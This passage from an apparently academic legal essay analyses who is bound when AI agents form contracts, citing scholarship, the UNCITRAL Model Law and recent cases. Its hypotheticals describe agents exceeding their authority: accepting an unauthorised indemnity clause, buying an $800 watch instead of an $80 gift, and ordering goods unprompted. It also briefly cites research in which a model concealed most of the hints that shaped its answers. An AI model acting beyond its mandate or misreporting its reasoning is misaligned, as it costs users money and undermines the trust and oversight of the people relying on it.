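The doctrine of mistake would probably not help the company much. An indemnity clause is a term of the contract, and the agent was not working as the company meant it to, so the company has a better argument on that point than Quoine's customers had. But it would still have to address what each supplier knew. A price 250 times the market rate is an obvious error, whereas a clause that favours the supplier may look like an ordinary concession, particularly if it came from the supplier's own standard terms. The company's best case would be against a supplier that had asked for the clause for years and always been refused. If that supplier's sales manager saw on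 Saturday that the agent was suddenly accepting the clause, and left the sales program running, then under the *Quoine* majority's reasoning the manager's knowledge would count against the supplier for Sunday's orders. An American court would apply its own state's law of mistake, but would also need to consider each supplier separately.

The company might argue instead that it never authorised its agent to grant indemnities, which is the kind of limit Kerr wanted to borrow from agency law. Monday's events matter here because, under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act adopts the act as its own. In Hoffman's account, this includes terms the principal never saw. The company cannot take the parts and refuse the indemnity that came with them. If it pleads ignorance, a supplier will reply that the company was wilfully blind.

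The strength of that reply depends on what the company knew or chose not to find out. A warehouse worker who signs for a delivery without knowing about the order is not wilfully blind, since ignorance alone is not enough. If a company lawyer later reads one of the orders and the company goes on accepting deliveries, ratification becomes much easier to prove. A company that decided from the outset never to check its agent's contracts would also be in a weak position.

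On Mik's view, the suppliers would hardly need to rely on ratification. Ratification cures a lack of authority, and if the orders were the company's own statements, they already bind it. The company's conduct on Monday would still matter if it pleaded mistake, because a party that discovers an error and carries on with the contract can lose the right to set the contract aside. Whether the issue is ratification or mistake, the company therefore has a strong reason to act as soon as anyone finds the clause.

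The scale makes that difficult. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which summarises an interview with Hoffman and McCormack, mentions class actions over errors repeated across thousands or millions of transactions, and the difficulty of proving what an agent agreed to. A purchasing clerk who misunderstood the company's policy on indemnities might sign a dozen bad contracts before a manager noticed. Here the company would have to find the affected orders among 12,000, notify hundreds of suppliers and perhaps send back parts its factories were already using.

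## Has the conclusion held up since 2020?

Mik's conclusion has held up well. Later writers and lawmakers have mostly reached the same conclusion, and the strongest objection, published in 2026, weakens the theory behind the conclusion more than the conclusion itself. But the operator has become harder to identify, because consumers now shop through agents that other companies build and run.

### Writers who reach the same result

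In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a National University of Singapore working paper, Seng and Tan (2021) argue that software is an instrument of the person who uses it, not that person's legal agent. They do not cite Mik. They borrow an illustration from the American Restatement of Agency, in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays later. If one day the dog goes without being told, the man still owes for the beer. Nobody needs to treat the dog as his representative, because the man himself is buying the beer, using the dog to do it.

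Chopra and White had complained that treating machines as tools led American courts to inconsistent results. In one of their cases, about a bag left in a bank's night depository, the court found that the bank had not yet become the customer's debtor. Seng and Tan argue that the court regarded the deposit as an offer that the bank still had to accept, so the lack of a human at the hatch was not the obstacle. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later ruled that a night deposit could create a contract of debt.

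Part of Mik's argument has aged badly. Mik says that existing systems are "Weak AI", unable to solve an arbitrarily wide range of tasks, including new ones. That is hard to maintain now that AI has proved open conjectures. Mik's stronger argument is that software, however clever, cannot be a legal agent until the law recognises it as a person.

*Intention to be Bound when Forming Contracts by Automated Means* (Drazdauskas, 2024) relies on Mik's 2020 article and sets out her three arguments for attribution.

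The first argument is a reply to the complaint that the operator did not know about the contract. Someone who sets up a computer to make contracts intends in advance to make them without knowing about each one, since that is the purpose of automation. Contract law also does not require both sides to form their intentions at the same moment. Drazdauskas adds the example of a bus company, which does not know about each passenger who boards and stamps a ticket.

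The second is the objective theory: since a party's private reasoning does not count, it makes no difference if a computer does it.

The third is that the computer is a tool, because no system switches itself on. If a company knows its system may produce unpredictable terms and still makes it available to counterparties, it shows that it is willing to contract on those terms. Treating the system as a tool also puts the risk on the people who program or control it, which encourages them to be careful.

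The tool argument is Mik's best reply to Kerr, who thought an unforeseen offer was the program's conduct, not the operator's. Mik holds that the operator's conduct was putting an unpredictable program to use. Surprisingly, this argument is more convincing for a learning system than for a simple one, because the owner of a basic reordering program with a hidden bug never agreed to unpredictable terms. For the simple program, Mik has to rely on the objective theory and the allocation of risk instead.

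Mik limits her claim to the common law, but Drazdauskas extends it to Lithuania, where, under the civil code, an offer takes effect when the other party receives it. He also cites German writers who disagree because they think a person contributes too little to an autonomous system's output for it to count as that person's declaration. He surveyed court decisions and found no real difficulty with attribution, though in several of them nobody had raised the issue. The decisions are some evidence that the problem is "non-existent" in practice, but they do not show how a court would rule if someone argued the point about a system that chose its own terms.

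Zhai addresses such systems directly and concludes that neither their legal status nor the validity of their contracts requires special rules. Zhai does not mention Mik in the abstract.

### Can two zombies make a contract?

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, challenges the objective theory of contract, which Mik relies on. His "zombies" are systems that behave like people but have no mental states. According to Hoffman's summary of the paper, Toomey imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replying "You got a deal!" A reasonable observer would think they had agreed, so a court should enforce the deal if the objective theory is a complete account of contract law. Toomey thinks this is absurd and concludes that the theory cannot be right in that strong form.

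The first of the two steps in his argument concerns meaning. Some philosophers hold that a statement means whatever the speaker intends to communicate, and a language model does not intend to communicate anything. Others think sentences have a literal meaning of their own, but they still require an intentional source somewhere, so if clouds happened to form the words of a promise, nobody would have promised anything.

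The second step is about why courts enforce contracts. The usual reasons include respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise. Toomey argues that all of these reasons depend on the mental states of persons, so none applies to a deal between two models.

Toomey prefers the legal scholar Larry Solan's view that the objective theory is a rule of evidence. On this view, courts want to enforce what people actually agreed to, but they distrust a party who later claims to have been joking. Toomey would still enforce a contract in which two people agree to be bound by a model's output, because the agreement is theirs.

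Neither Toomey's abstract nor Hoffman's reply mentions Mik, and the argument about meaning does little to weaken her conclusion, because she also believes that language models do not understand words. She writes that contractual documents which nobody has signed or otherwise adopted are "only pieces of paper covered in words". So she has no reason to find a contract between two models that nobody is using to trade. The factory's purchasing program is different because the factory chose to use it. Similarly, if a shopkeeper photographed Toomey's cloud and hung the picture in his window as a special offer, customers could fairly treat the words as his.

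The argument about enforcement is a bigger problem for Mik. Suppose the factory has reliable records showing that no employee saw the widget order or had anything like it in mind. If courts ignore private intentions only because people lie about them, the factory can argue that its records remove that reason. It would still have intended, in general, to buy components through the program, but someone would have to explain why that is enough to bind it to this order.

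Hoffman agrees with much of Toomey's theory but thinks the example of two unconnected models is too easy, because real agents work for companies and their deals affect people. He makes three objections.

American statutes already provide for contracts between programs, and Hoffman reads them as attributing a program's output to its operator. Toomey replies that this attribution is a fiction that itself needs justifying. The statutes are a good answer to Toomey on what American law is, but they don't justify that law, and they don't support Mik's argument in countries that lack them.

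Hoffman also points to reliance, as when a supplier has already shipped the widgets. This answers Toomey on his own terms, because the supplier's staff are people who believed they had a sale. The argument is weaker when two programs make a deal at night and one company cancels before anyone at the other has seen the deal.

The remaining objection covers that case. If "my agent did it, not me" were a defence, operators would use agents more aggressively and disown the results when it suited them. The factory could keep the widgets when the price rose and cancel the order when it fell, and the supplier would bear the loss either way. I find this the most persuasive of the three objections, and it supports Mik's point that the risk should fall on whoever controls the system. Toomey's example therefore defeats a theory that would enforce words nobody had put forward, but Mik does not need that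 theory.

### Bound to what?

In a later post, *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman separates the question of whether a party is bound from that of what it is bound to. When a term is ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood it to mean. A company's records may show what its agent was told to do and what it agreed to, but they are much less reliable evidence of why the agent agreed. Hoffman cites 2025 research by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only about a quarter of the planted hints that had changed its answers.

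This looks like a problem of interpretation, which Mik's claim does not cover, but it can become one of formation. In Raffles v Wichelhaus, the contract referred to a ship called Peerless, and two ships had that name. If nothing favours one meaning, a court may find that the parties never agreed. Hoffman worries that this could become common between agents with no past dealings or shared trade usage to settle what they meant.

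Mik could fairly answer that the doctrine is old and works the same way for people. Some evidence also suggests that courts can learn more from a contract's text than lawyers assume. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked practising lawyers and language models to predict them. The lawyers got 59% right and the models 88%. But predicting a missing term is not quite the same as interpreting an ambiguous one, and contracts that two agents improvise may be less predictable than those in the study.

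Basu and Sahoo (2025), in *Contracting With Artificial Intelligence*, object more generally to the assumption that AI in contracting is harmless. They argue that removing people from contract formation challenges the theories underlying contract law, and that enforcing the resulting contracts needs a strong justification. Their abstract does not name Mik, who argues only that such contracts can be valid, and a valid contract can still do a consumer a great deal of harm.

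### What have lawmakers and tribunals done?

The clearest official support for Mik's conclusion is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is a template that has no force until a country enacts it.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to prevent attribution. The law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems as well as deterministic ones like the one in *Quoine*. Under this rule, the widget order is attributed to the factory, whether or not the program rewrote its own instructions.

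Article 8 is an optional rule for unexpected actions. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the operator could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the operator did not expect it. Under this rule, a supplier could not collect $100 each for $1 widgets. The rule would help less against the indemnity clause in Hoffman's 12,000 transactions, because a supplier might have no reason to think the clause was unexpected.

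The test is closer to Lord Mance's dissent in *Quoine* than to the majority's approach, because it does not depend on what a programmer actually foresaw. But it does not specify when the other party must have had the knowledge, which mattered in that case.

The United Nations drafted a law on automated contracting, which may seem odd if such contracting raises no doctrinal problem. According to the guide, people had questioned the validity of these contracts because it can be hard to trace an AI system's output to the will of a particular party. Mik could reply that legislation is a sensible way to settle even a mistaken doubt. That reply works for article 7, but less well for article 8, which deals with a question that divided the judges in *Quoine*.

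Enactment may be slow. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft terms that businesses can adopt in the meantime.

Commentators often cite Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal decision, as authority for attributing a chatbot's statements to the business that uses it. As Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* recounts, the airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's terms allowed no such refund after purchase. Air Canada's defence was that the chatbot, as a legal entity distinct from the airline, had to answer for what it told customers. The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and held the airline liable for the refund.

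The airline's argument relied on the kind of separation that Mik rejects, and it failed. But the case was about a chatbot's misstatement. The chatbot did not sell the ticket or negotiate its terms, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether software had formed a contract.

No court seems to have ruled since 2020 on a contract made by an AI agent. The closest case is Amazon v Perplexity, which a US federal appeals court decided in August 2026. Amazon had obtained an order keeping Perplexity's shopping agent off its website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the anti-hacking laws it relied on. The court reasoned that when a customer uses the agent to shop, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

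The court took this view even though Perplexity's servers helped steer the agent. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the agent sends the servers screenshots from the customer's computer and receives instructions for navigating the site. The court was interpreting anti-hacking statutes, so it did not decide whether the customer also places the order, though its reasoning could easily be extended to say so. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that the result depended on how this particular tool worked and that contract claims remain open. Ballard Spahr (2026) likewise stresses that the agent ran through the customer's own account and device.

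### Who is the operator?

In Mik's standard case, one company owns the program, controls it and wants the goods, but with a consumer's shopping agent, those roles belong to different parties. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, are an example. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web on its own initiative and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

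Suppose a woman asks her Dot to buy her brother a birthday present for about $80, and it buys an $800 watch that the shop will not take back. The shop received an order from her account, paid for with her card, and could reasonably think she wanted the watch. OpenAI never offered to buy the watch. Article 7 would also attribute the order to her, because she used the system to buy a present. The doctrine of mistake would not help her, because $800 is the watch's normal price and the shop had no reason to suspect an error.

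So the woman is the operator, and the contract is attributed to her. But one of Mik's reasons for attribution is that the risk should fall on whoever can best control the system, and that reason now fits this case badly. She could have set a spending limit, if the Dot offered one, but she cannot test or correct the model, which OpenAI can do.

The better answer is to hold her to the contract with the shop and ask separately whether she can recover the money from OpenAI. Seng and Tan divide losses similarly in automated bidding on eBay. A user who enters the wrong maximum bid bears the loss, while eBay bears the risk of malfunctions because it develops and runs the software. But, as Hoffman notes, AI providers' terms commonly disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of the output. The rules of contract formation will not override those disclaimers, though consumer law may override some of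 them.

Drazdauskas describes a proposal by the European Law Institute that would attribute a digital assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, but with safeguards. The consumer might be able to approve contracts before they took effect, or at least to switch the assistant off at any time. An approval step would have saved the woman $800 but removed some of the convenience she was paying for.

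Attribution itself is less certain if she never asked for a purchase. Say she connects her shopping account so that the Dot can track deliveries, and it decides to order a new kettle. The order looks the same to the shop as one she requested, but she did not use the system "for that purpose". Mik could say that the user took the risk by connecting an account that could buy things. That seems unfair if OpenAI had told her that the Dot would only track deliveries, and a court would probably want to know what she had permitted, which is very close to asking about the agent's authority, as Kerr proposed.

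Patel observes in *Contracting by Agent* that assent becomes harder to locate when it is spread across a user's settings, permissions and the agent's own steps. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) add that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register linking each agent to an identified person or company. Although they are promoting their own design for such a system, the gap they describe is real.

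More companies are involved when businesses trade this way. Hoffman lists the companies that could face claims over one failed transaction: the buyer, the supplier, the procurement platform, the provider of the agent framework, the model provider, the vendors of connected tools and the payment processor. Most are not parties to the sale. A model provider might owe the buyer compensation for a defective service even though it bought nothing from the supplier.

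The procurement platform is the hardest party to classify. If it orders in the buyer's name with the buyer's permission, the buyer is the operator for that purchase. If it orders 4,000 towels in its own name to pass on to a hotel group, a supplier who has never heard of the hotels could reasonably think it was dealing with the platform. The platform may have to pay for the towels itself, even if the hotel group chose them and another company's model placed the order.
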